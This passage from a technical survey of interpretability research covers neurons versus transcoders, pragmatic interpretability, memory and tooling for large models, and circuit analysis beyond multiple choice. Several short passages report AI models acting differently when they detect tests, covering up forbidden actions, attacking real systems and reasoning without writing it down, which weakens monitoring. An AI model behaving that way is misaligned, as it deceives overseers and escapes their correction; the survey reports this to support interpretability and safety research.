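These methods all assume that neurons are unsuitable as features. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons by zeroing all activations below a threshold and treating the rest as features. Separate transcoders beat these neurons on every measure, and CLTs beat both. In late 2026, however, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in the Anthropic Fellows program argued that neurons had been dismissed too early.

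Cammarata, who helped to discover some of the original evidence for superposition in image models, now thinks that evidence was misread. The best-known example seemed to show a network storing a car feature among unrelated dog neurons for later layers to read. On re-examination, nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, were interpretable, but 99–100% were after architectural improvements that changed neither the model's size nor its training data. Cammarata's alternative explanation is that neurons grow offshoots. One neuron detected the letters "iy", later "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" unless one has watched the neuron develop.

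In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3 32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

#### Measurements on Qwen and Llama

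More systematic measurements came in November 2026 from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and reported that

- removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%;
- most neurons had a single role, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, when the researchers traced which neurons drive them and which use their output;
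- a judge model that read an AI-written description of a neuron could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text;
- predicting strong activations from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

The first result is less dramatic than it sounds, because small changes in loss can matter a lot. In the scaling formula that DeepMind fitted to Chinchilla, loss cannot fall below 1.69. If a model's loss is 2.0, a 2.9% increase is nearly a fifth of the part that training can reduce, and by that formula is equivalent to cutting compute about threefold. That is still much less than Bushnaq's estimate for inserting one SAE. But the remaining 7.8% of neurons would be some 36,000 at every token in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000, compared with 235 active features in Haiku.

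The 95% figure comes from an easy comparison, since a neuron for Colorado, for example, will rarely fire on random text. Simulating how strongly a neuron fires at each token is much harder, and the 73% figure applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that only strong activations matter, because neurons have most of their effect when their activation is in the top or bottom 3%.

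In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to interpret neurons by their output vectors rather than by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by these inputs, but its output promotes "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

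When neurons' outputs were moved to other layers, they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making the model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. So knowledge may be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

None of this shows that superposition is absent from the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B's 459,000 neurons all write into a stream of width 4,096, so at most 4,096 of their output vectors can be at right angles to one another. A model can have both clean neurons and overlapping directions, and a method that reads the stream still has to deal with the overlap.

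#### A reply about the test data

The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that Goodfire's results may depend on the texts Goodfire used. It argues that interpretability is meant to predict surprising behaviour, so a description has to work on unusual inputs and be more informative than reading the prompt. It suggests testing on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, strange tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt.

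This seems right insofar as a tidy description is most likely to fail on a neuron's rare activations. It applies equally to transcoder features, whose labels also come from the texts that activate them most. The warning from Méloux and colleagues about random networks applies to both neurons and transcoder features. Goodfire included random directions as a baseline, but that is a different control from repeating the whole analysis on an untrained model.

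### Should anyone still aim for a full explanation?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal in December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it still seems far out of reach, and that past successes came from partial understanding. They now prefer to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

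Work on SAEs in 2024 was one reason Nanda's team turned to pragmatic interpretability. For months they reduced reconstruction error at a given sparsity without learning whether the features were useful. When they tried practical tasks, classifiers built on SAE features mostly didn't generalise better to new kinds of data, contrary to their prediction. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but perform worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

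The other main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the average difference in activations between test-like and realistic prompts. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not do better than this simple method.

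The DeepMind team doesn't claim that more ambitious work is useless or should stop, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But according to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

One commenter on the team's post objected that requiring a path to impact in advance steers people away from major discoveries, and that Newton or Darwin could not have supplied one. Nanda and colleagues concede that basic science may produce the largest breakthroughs, but reply that researchers already prefer it, so the next person to choose a project should probably choose a practical one. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different worry, that tools which describe activations in words can fabricate the thoughts researchers hope to monitor.

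Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding models' mechanisms and now favours work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, but translating activations into text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, is proving tractable.

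But Lindsey's reasons are at least as much about how models now behave. Recent Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. These reasons for urgency would hold even if a full explanation were eventually possible.

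Cammarata draws the opposite conclusion about the long run, arguing that if a network's own neurons are the right units, researchers don't have to train an imperfect copy before they can start, and AI agents can test explanations of millions of neurons in parallel. Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but presents the essay as a working hypothesis. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was particularly interested in this work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

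Even a correct description of every neuron would not explain where attention heads attend or how thousands of neurons combine to produce a behaviour. Partial descriptions might still be useful, and Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome any method, however complex, that demonstrably works on a practical task. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on such tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

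## Memory, hardware and software

All the methods described so far read or change values inside a running model. A small model fits on one graphics processor (GPU), with room to store every value it computes. With a large model, researchers have to choose which values to store, and they need software that can access the right ones in a model spread over several GPUs.

These obstacles seem to affect which models people study. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open models. In 2019–2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied; by 2024, it was 10.3 times as large. A shortage of capable open models can't fully explain the widening gap, because 60.6% of the papers since February 2023 still used models that score below 40% on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%.

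### A memory budget for 70 billion parameters

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and a residual stream of width 8,192. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, its weights take up 140 GB, so they fit on two 80 GB GPUs with 20 GB to spare.

The table shows the memory needed to save each kind of internal value for one prompt. $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer, $n$ the number of tokens in the prompt and $d$ the width of the residual stream. Each layer has $4d$ neurons, and the vocabulary has $V$ = 128,000 tokens.

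| Saved values | How many numbers | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after every layer | $Lnd$ | 1.3 GB | 43 GB |
| Every head's output before $W_O$ | $Lnd$ | 1.3 GB | 43 GB |
| Neuron activations | $4Lnd$ | 5.4 GB | 172 GB |
| Attention patterns | $LHn^2$ | 11 GB | 11 TB |
| Logit lens scores for every layer | $LnV$ | 21 GB | 670 GB |
| Every head's output after $W_O$ | $LHnd$ | 86 GB | 2.7 TB |

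On the short prompt, the residual stream and the attention patterns fit into the spare 20 GB. A batch of 32 such prompts takes 32 times as much memory, so even the residual stream no longer fits. On the long prompt, the attention patterns take up far more memory than anything else because their size grows with the square of the prompt's length. No token attends to later ones, so half of each pattern is zeros, but leaving out the zeros only halves the memory the patterns need.

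### Storing less

The 86 GB for the heads' full outputs is avoidable at no loss. Each head first computes a vector $z$ with only 128 entries, and $W_O$ then spreads it over all 8,192 entries of the stream. For direct logit attribution, let $u$ be the difference between the unembedding columns of the right and wrong answers. Then

$$(z\,W_O)\cdot u = z \cdot (W_O\,u)$$

The vector $W_O u$ also has 128 entries and is the same for every token, so researchers can compute it once per head and score all heads from the 1.3 GB of small vectors.

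Other ways of saving memory lose information. Keeping the residual stream only at the last token takes 1.3 MB, and keeping only the last token's row of every attention pattern takes 336 MB even on the long prompt. In Chinchilla, for example, someone who had stored activations only at the last token would have missed the MLPs that act at the letters' positions.

Researchers can also recompute values instead of storing them. A layer can be rerun from the residual stream at its start, and in an 80-layer model this takes about one eightieth of a forward pass. Recomputing is worthwhile for inspecting a few layers, but less so for activation patching, which already needs a forward pass for every component.

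If the weights don't fit on one GPU, there are two main ways to split them. Pipeline parallelism puts whole layers on different GPUs. Each layer's values stay together, but the GPUs have to wait for one another unless several batches are in progress. Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix, so each GPU computes some of the heads and neurons, and the GPUs add up their partial results after each block. An analyst who reads a block's output on one GPU before this addition gets only a partial result.

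#### Lower precision

Storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits reduces them from 140 GB to about 70 or 35 GB. The analysis then describes the compressed model, whose components may behave a little differently from the original's. This is fine if the compressed model is the one people use. Otherwise, researchers should check a sample of the results at full precision.

Even 16 bits can be too few to measure small effects. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If patching a head should raise a logit from 20 to 20.05, the computed logit stays at 20 and the head seems to have no effect. Computing the logits in 32 bits from the final residual stream removes this rounding error, but not those from earlier layers.

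### Why fast attention never stores the pattern

Most current software computes attention with fused kernels such as FlashAttention. These are GPU programs that do the whole calculation without ever writing out the table of attention weights. For one query with scores $s_j$, the head's output before $W_O$ is

$$z = \frac{N}{Z}, \qquad N = \sum_j e^{s_j}\, v_j, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

The kernel reads the keys and values in blocks and keeps running totals of $N$ and $Z$. Suppose the exponentials for three tokens are 1, 2 and 5, and their values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30. After a block containing the first two tokens, $N$ is 50 and $Z$ is 3. After the third token, $N$ is 200 and $Z$ is 8, so the output is 25. The first token's attention weight is 1/8, but by the time $Z$ reaches 8, the kernel has discarded that token's exponential. (Real kernels also rescale the totals to avoid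 very large numbers.) The kernel computes the correct output, apart from rounding, without ever storing the attention pattern in memory.

An analyst who wants the attention pattern can switch to eager attention, the slower standard implementation. Alternatively, they can save the queries and keys and recompute the pattern one head at a time, which takes 2.1 GB per head on the long prompt. Patching the attention weights requires eager attention, but patching queries, keys, values or head outputs doesn't.

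Some calculations that seem to need the pattern can do without it. One is AtP\*'s estimate for a query. The gradient with respect to an attention weight is just $v_j \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to $z$, so the estimate simplifies to

$$\sum_j (A'_j - A_j)\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial A_j} = \sum_j (A'_j - A_j)\, v_j \cdot g = (z' - z)\cdot g$$

Here $z'$ is the head's output with the corrupted query and the clean keys and values. A fast kernel can compute $z'$ directly.

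### Why gradients need more memory

During a forward pass, the software can discard a layer's intermediate values as soon as the next layer has its input. A backward pass runs from output to input and needs those values again. For example, the derivative of $q \cdot k$ with respect to $q$ is $k$, so the key must still be available, and the derivative of a neuron's activation depends on the neuron's input.

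For each token and layer, this comes to roughly ten vectors as wide as the residual stream: the query, key and value vectors of all heads, their combined output, the inputs to two normalisations, and the neurons' inputs, which take as much space as four such vectors. That is about 13 GB for 1,024 tokens and 430 GB for 32,768, plus the attention patterns if the model runs with eager attention. PyTorch, the library that most open models run on, normally also computes a gradient for every weight, which would take another 140 GB. Interpretability researchers rarely need these weight gradients and can turn them off to save this memory.

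The usual remedy is gradient checkpointing, which keeps only the residual stream at the start of each layer (1.3 GB on the short prompt) and reruns each layer when the backward pass reaches it. The reruns add roughly one extra forward pass. For attribution patching, the software can also multiply each gradient by the activation difference as soon as both are available, then keep only one score per component.

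Attribution graphs also need memory for the transcoders. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps the decoders on disk until it uses them, because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model. This made it possible to trace circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. The model still had to fit on one GPU. The number of active features also grows in proportion to the prompt's length, so the table of connections between them grows with the square of that length. At 235 active features per token, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full table for 1,024 tokens would take about 116 GB in 16 bits. The library therefore lets users limit how many features it traces.

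### Reimplementing a model or wrapping it

Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens loaded every model's weights into a single common implementation of the transformer, so an analysis written for one model worked on all the others. But developers had to reimplement each new architecture, and any difference from the original code could introduce errors. Version 3 reversed this approach in April 2026 (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). It runs the original code from Hugging Face, the main library of open models, and adds uniform names for each model's parts. It supports 48 architectures, up from about two dozen model families.

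This change can cause wrong scores in direct logit attribution. The TransformerLens migration guide explains that older versions folded the normalisation's gain into the neighbouring weights by default, but version 3 leaves the weights unchanged unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. A script that relies on the old behaviour could therefore leave out the gain. At its release, version 3 also didn't support splitting a model across GPUs or loading it in lower precision, but Larson hoped to add both features within three months.

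NNsight has always wrapped each model's original code, and it works with any PyTorch model. The user writes ordinary Python that refers to a layer's output as if it already existed, and the library runs each step when the model reaches that layer. NNsight keeps only the values the user marks for saving, so its memory use depends mainly on that choice.

Wrapping a model preserves its behaviour, but architectures name their parts differently. For example, the list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a small library, built on NNsight, that gives these parts common names in more than 50 models.

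#### What nnterp checks

The best evidence that nnterp's checks are useful is a change they caught in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library. The layers of Qwen and Llama models began to return a single tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple with that tensor as its first item. Older analysis code that selected the first item now got only the first prompt in the batch, so an intervention meant for every prompt would change just one, without any error message. Dumas reports that nnterp detected the change on the day it appeared.

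It did so because it runs tests whenever it loads a model. The tests check that outputs have the expected shapes, attention weights add up to one, interventions change the output, and skipping layers has sensible effects. Dumas describes these as sanity checks and warns that they may miss subtle bugs. Access to attention weights requires eager attention and depends on variable names in the original code, so an update can break it.

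#### Speed and memory measurements

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries on a machine with four H100 GPUs. Patching a batch of 32 indirect-object sentences in Llama 3.1 8B took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds with each library. Loading the model took 21 seconds with TransformerLens, which had to convert the weights, and about 5 to 6 seconds with the others. These results predate TransformerLens 3.0. Dumas cites this comparison as showing that NNsight also uses less memory than TransformerLens, but the comparison mainly measured time.

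For a model of this size, the choice of library hardly affects how long patching takes. Which features each library supports matters more, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude.

### Tools built on fast inference engines

Companies that serve models to many users run them on inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which are much faster than Hugging Face's code. These engines gain speed partly by combining tokens from unrelated requests into one batch and splitting long prompts into pieces. An interpretability tool therefore has to match each activation to its token and prompt.

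*vLLM-Lens* presents a plug-in for saving model activations in vLLM. In its developers' test, OPT 30B generated 1,000 responses while each tool saved the residual stream at one layer. The plug-in was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face's code, 10.6 times faster than NNsight's vLLM version at the time, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without saving activations.

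This speed advantage is probably much smaller for patching, which would explain the near-equal times above. Generating a response takes one forward pass per token, and vLLM is designed to batch that work efficiently, whereas patching a short, fixed prompt takes a single pass per component. The developers warn that they had tuned the plug-in on the machine they used for the test. An unreleased version of NNsight was equally fast on one GPU but 1.9 times slower on four.

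They then used the plug-in to run three lie-detection probes (classifiers that read the residual stream) on 371 conversations with much larger models:

| Model | Parameters | H100 GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1 min 58 s |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM 5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 min 26 s |

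A trillion parameters would take 2 TB at 16 bits each, but 16 GPUs with 80 GB each have only 1.28 TB. The Kimi run must therefore have used lower precision, as the GLM run did.

Researchers can read the residual stream of a trillion-parameter model within minutes, as these runs show. The plug-in gives access only to the residual stream, not to individual heads or neurons, so the runs don't show that circuit analysis works at that size. Other tools give access to more of the model. vLLM Hook covers attention patterns and heads, and *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a vLLM-based engine from Neuronpedia with 34 standard access points. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's code on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Neuronpedia also compared the engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in some of the other tools.

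#### Saving activations in bulk

Training a sparse autoencoder requires activations from a large amount of text. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes saving one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens in Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model. The saved activations took up about 33 TB after compression. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the budget, the same number of tokens would take up 49 TB uncompressed.

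Goodfire modified SGLang and fed it existing text, so the model could process many tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. The system read the residual stream right after the GPUs had added up their partial results, so it captured complete activations rather than fragments. It copied the activations into spare GPU memory, and separate processes then moved them to disk while the model kept running. Each group of eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, the whole job takes about six hours on ten groups, compared with close to a week for a simpler approach on the same hardware.

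### Shared access through the National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers without enough GPUs can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service that Northeastern University developed and runs on a computing cluster at the University of Illinois. It keeps models loaded and lets many people run experiments on the same copy. The user writes an experiment in NNsight and adds the setting `remote=True`. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the process,

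1. the user's computer loads the model's structure without its weights, and NNsight records the experiment as a graph of operations, including where each one reads or changes a value in the model;
2. NNsight sends this graph to NDIF, which passes it to the GPUs that hold the model;
3. every GPU receives the whole graph and runs it on its own share of the weights;
4. NDIF collects the results and returns the values that the user chose to save.

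Download time depends heavily on what the user saves. At 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of the paper's tests, the residual stream described in the memory budget would take 22 seconds to download, and the attention patterns for the same 1,024 tokens would take three minutes. If the experiment computes the logit difference on NDIF's servers, NDIF has to send back only one number. Petals, an older system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, has to send activations to the user and back for each intervention. It was about as fast as NDIF for ordinary use but much slower for patching.

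In tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, NDIF was faster than loading and running the model locally when the model had about 3 billion parameters or more. Most of this advantage comes from skipping the loading time, so someone who already has the hardware and keeps a model loaded would benefit much less.

The NDIF service's *Get Started* page lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, so few university groups could run it themselves. Users can also request other models, including training checkpoints, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*.

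NDIF users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, but anyone can install NNsight on their own hardware. If a model's developer restricts who may download it, the same restriction applies on NDIF. Users can't permanently change the shared model because their experiments use copies of its parameters.

### Models with closed weights

Outsiders can't use these tools on models like Claude, Gemini or the models behind ChatGPT, because the companies that make them don't publish the weights. Customers can send prompts and read the responses, which is enough for simple input attribution. But they can't save activations, patch or disable a head, compute gradients, train a transcoder or even apply the logit lens.

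Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could accept NNsight experiments on their own servers while keeping the weights secret. But the companies would have to restrict what users save. Much of a transformer consists of matrix multiplications, and someone with the inputs and outputs of one multiplication for 8,192 suitable tokens could solve for the entire matrix. Returning only a few numbers per experiment would reduce this risk, but would also rule out work that needs many activations, such as training dictionaries.

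For now, outsiders have to test findings about closed models on open ones. The replication of the Jacobian lens results on Qwen, for example, can't confirm what Anthropic reported about the internal states of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

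## Tasks beyond multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are convenient for circuit analysis because the answer is a single token, the wrong answers form a short list, the important positions line up from one prompt to the next, and it's easy to make a second prompt that differs in one detail. The prompts given to Chinchilla ended with an open bracket, so that the next token had to be a letter. Researchers studying how a model writes a summary, a program or a poem have to construct these features or do without them. They have found substitutes for each, but many of these split a long output into single-token decisions, which restores much of the convenience of multiple choice.

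### Scoring an answer of several tokens

The simplest way to score a longer answer is to look only at its first token. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, do this for arithmetic word problems, and acknowledge that it doesn't fully evaluate the answer. An invented example shows how it can mislead. Suppose the right answer is 42, the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, and an experimenter patches one head with its output from a corrupted prompt:

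| | Probability of "4" | Probability of "2" after "4" | Probability of "42" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| After patching | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The model now nearly always gets the second digit wrong, and the log-probability of the whole answer falls by 2.1. The log-probability of the first token rises by 0.12, so measuring that token alone would wrongly suggest that the head had slightly lowered the probability of the right answer.

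The remedy is to add up the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before token $t$. If the experimenter appends the answer to the prompt, a single forward pass gives every term. The sum is differentiable, so attribution patching still works. When the experimenter compares a right answer with a wrong one, the two should have the same number of tokens, because each extra token lowers the sum.

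This measure still depends on one exact wording. If a patch makes the model write "forty-two", the probability of "42" drops even though the answer is still right. A summary has thousands of acceptable versions, so the probability of any one version is poor evidence of whether the model would write a good summary.

An open-ended question also has no fixed list of wrong answers, so Dura and colleagues subtract the logit of whichever wrong token scores highest. This works for any question, but a patch can change which wrong token scores highest, so two patches may be scored against different tokens. They therefore also measure how far the whole next-token distribution is from the one they want to reproduce.

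#### Judges and directions

When many wordings are acceptable, a second language model can grade the output. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used such a judge to sort responses to a blackmail scenario into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. But the model has to sample text before the judge can grade it, so the grade has no ordinary gradient with respect to the model's activations, and attribution patching in its usual form cannot be used.

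Judged outcomes are also noisy. If a behaviour occurs in about half of all responses, the difference between two conditions with 100 responses each has a standard error of 7 percentage points. A single head will rarely have an effect that large. Detecting a change of 2 points at two standard errors takes about 5,000 responses per condition, or about 26 million to test all 5,120 heads in Chinchilla.

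A direction in activation space avoids generating any text. The usual recipe takes the average internal state $h$ on two sets of prompts and subtracts one from the other:

$$d = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{set 1}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{set 2}], \qquad M = h \cdot d$$

Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, describe a direction that separates questions requiring reasoning, such as school mathematics problems, from questions requiring only recall. A number $M$ computed from such a direction can replace the logit difference in patching, and it has a gradient. But they warn that a direction can carry information the model never uses, so a circuit for $M$ may explain only how the model comes to represent that information.

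### Grouping tokens by role

Automatic methods for finding circuits usually avoid the problem of aligning positions by adding up each edge's scores over the whole prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out two errors this causes. An edge that scores +8 at one position and −8 at another totals zero. An edge that scores 0.5 at each of 20 positions totals 10, which ranks it above an edge that scores 8 at the one position where it matters.

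To see how common these errors are, the researchers ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task with and without each error. Either error changed about 17% of the edges in the top 1%, while using a different part of the dataset changed only about 4%.

The method scores each edge separately at each position, including edges between positions. For each attention head, it swaps the key or value at one earlier position, or swaps the query only in its dot product with that position's key. As in AtP\*, it then computes the softmax exactly and uses a gradient only for the steps after it.

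Real prompts differ in length, so the researchers group tokens by role in what they call a schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" fills the role of subject. "Black Plague" fills the same role in another prompt, even though it has more tokens. The method adds up the scores within each role and then averages over prompts.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write these schemas and apply them to the data, but GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B made too many errors. Without further help, Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one group. When the researchers also marked the tokens with large gradients, Claude separated the century from the last two digits, as a human-designed schema did, and the smaller circuits became more faithful.

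The researchers used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. The tasks were identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, predicting later years in GPT-2 small, and deciding which of two professions a pronoun refers to, as a test of gender bias, in Llama 3 8B. In every case, circuits that specify token positions matched the full model's top token at much smaller sizes than circuits that don't. Part of this advantage comes from the comparison itself, because a circuit without positions has to include each edge at every position.

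A schema's roles must come in the same order in every prompt, and scores of opposite sign within one role can still cancel. The method suits sentences that vary in length but share a structure. A schema for a set of essays would be hard to write, and all the tasks tested here require the model to predict only the next word or so.

### Matched prompts for code

A corrupted version of a program has to remain a valid program, change the right answer, and keep every later token in the same position. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 sets of three short Python functions that meet these conditions. In one set, the original function checks for even numbers, and its wording matches its code. The second version changes "even" to "odd" in the wording but keeps the code, and the third keeps the wording but changes a 0 in the code to a 1.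 Each replacement has the same number of tokens as the original text in all four models they tested, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The models correctly predicted a function's output for 73–89% of the consistent versions but only 33–64% of the conflicting ones. Many of the wrong answers matched what the misleading name or comment suggested. These figures exaggerate how often ordinary code would mislead a model, because the researchers kept only pairs that had misled at least one of the four models.

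They then swapped the residual stream between versions, one layer and one group of tokens at a time, and measured how much of the logit gap between the two possible outputs moved with it:

| Where the swap worked best | Typical layer | Median share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tokens | 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| Last token | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The top and bottom rows are close to guaranteed. The prompts differ only at the changed tokens, so swapping those at the start of the network turns one prompt into the other, and swapping the last token's state at the end copies over the finished answer. The middle row is more informative. Half of the 720 runs had at most one such intermediate token, so the information doesn't simply spread through the rest of the program. But the researchers patched the whole residual stream, so they can't tell which heads or MLPs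 moved the information.

Writing unit tests is a more open-ended task. Each model wrote three assertions per function, such as one that `compute(4)` equals a certain value. Abdelsalam and colleagues then ended the prompt just before the expected value and patched as before. They found the same progression, with an additional stage at tokens the model had written. They had to leave out assertions whose expected value is the same under both readings of the function. Such assertions are themselves a problem, because they pass without revealing the conflict. The method also can't explain why a model tested the number 4 rather than another.

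The researchers doubt that their design would transfer directly to larger files or whole repositories, which often lack clean pairs and aligned tokens.

### Inputs of many thousands of tokens

Long inputs are difficult even if the answer is a single word, because each head has so many attention weights. Most of them are probably unimportant, so one can try to find the important ones without computing them all. The algorithm that Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, adapted from earlier work on fast attention does this for every head. For each block of, say, 32 tokens, it

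1. divides the earlier text into $k$ equal stretches;
2. splits each stretch in two and keeps the $k$ pieces with the strongest attention scores;
3. repeats this until the pieces are only 32 tokens long;
4. removes all other attention links and checks whether the model still produces the same next two tokens.

A search over $k$ then finds the smallest value that passes the check. For an input of $T$ tokens, the running time grows as $T \log T$ instead of $T^2$.

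Rosser and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They could remove 97–99% of the links from its written reasoning, which was 3,000 to 10,000 tokens long. They also tested Gemma 3 1B on finding a fact hidden in up to 20,000 tokens of text, and removed 90–96% of the links. Many links remain even after cuts this large. A head reading 10,000 tokens has about 50 million links, so removing 98% of them leaves a million.

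Requiring two tokens to match is also a lenient test for a text of several thousand tokens. Since $k$ is the same for every block, blocks near the end of the input lose a larger share of their links. At higher levels of pruning, the model could no longer find facts that appeared late in texts of more than 8,000 tokens.

In a 1,000-token example, Gemma found the hidden fact with $k = 6$ but not with $k = 3$. The links kept only with $k = 6$ formed two routes from the fact to the answer. Comparing the two settings is a neat way to isolate the links that account for the success, but the analysis covers only attention, not the MLPs.

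Another approach is to retrain the model to use fewer attention connections. Draye and colleagues' *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a preliminary test of this on Llama 3.2 1B with inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. The retrained model kept about 0.4% of its attention connections and found hidden facts as reliably as the dense version (91.9% against 91.8%). The paper describes inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

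### Reasoning in writing

Nearly all the methods so far explain one forward pass, in which a fixed input determines the logits. A model that reasons in writing samples a token, adds it to its input, and repeats this thousands of times. The same prompt can therefore lead to different reasoning and answers. An attention head might affect the answer only by making one word more likely early on, and patching that head at the final token would miss this effect because the word is already in the text.

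#### Resampling sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use the sentence as their unit of analysis. They studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. To measure the importance of a sentence $S_i$, they

1. cut the solution off just before $S_i$ and let the model continue 100 times;
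2. let it continue another 100 times with $S_i$ in place;
3. discard the continuations from step 1 that begin with a sentence similar in meaning to $S_i$;
4. compare the final answers in the two groups.

If $T_i$ is the sentence that replaces $S_i$, and $A'$ and $A$ are the final answers without and with $S_i$, this gives

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

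where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from".

In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four to get 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. Sentence 13 of its reasoning starts a conversion to decimal instead, and from there the model is much more likely to reach the right answer, 19. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, missed the importance of this sentence because the model hadn't done the calculation yet. Across the 20 solutions, sentences that make a plan or express doubt mattered more than those that carry out calculations, probably because the plan often determines which calculations follow.

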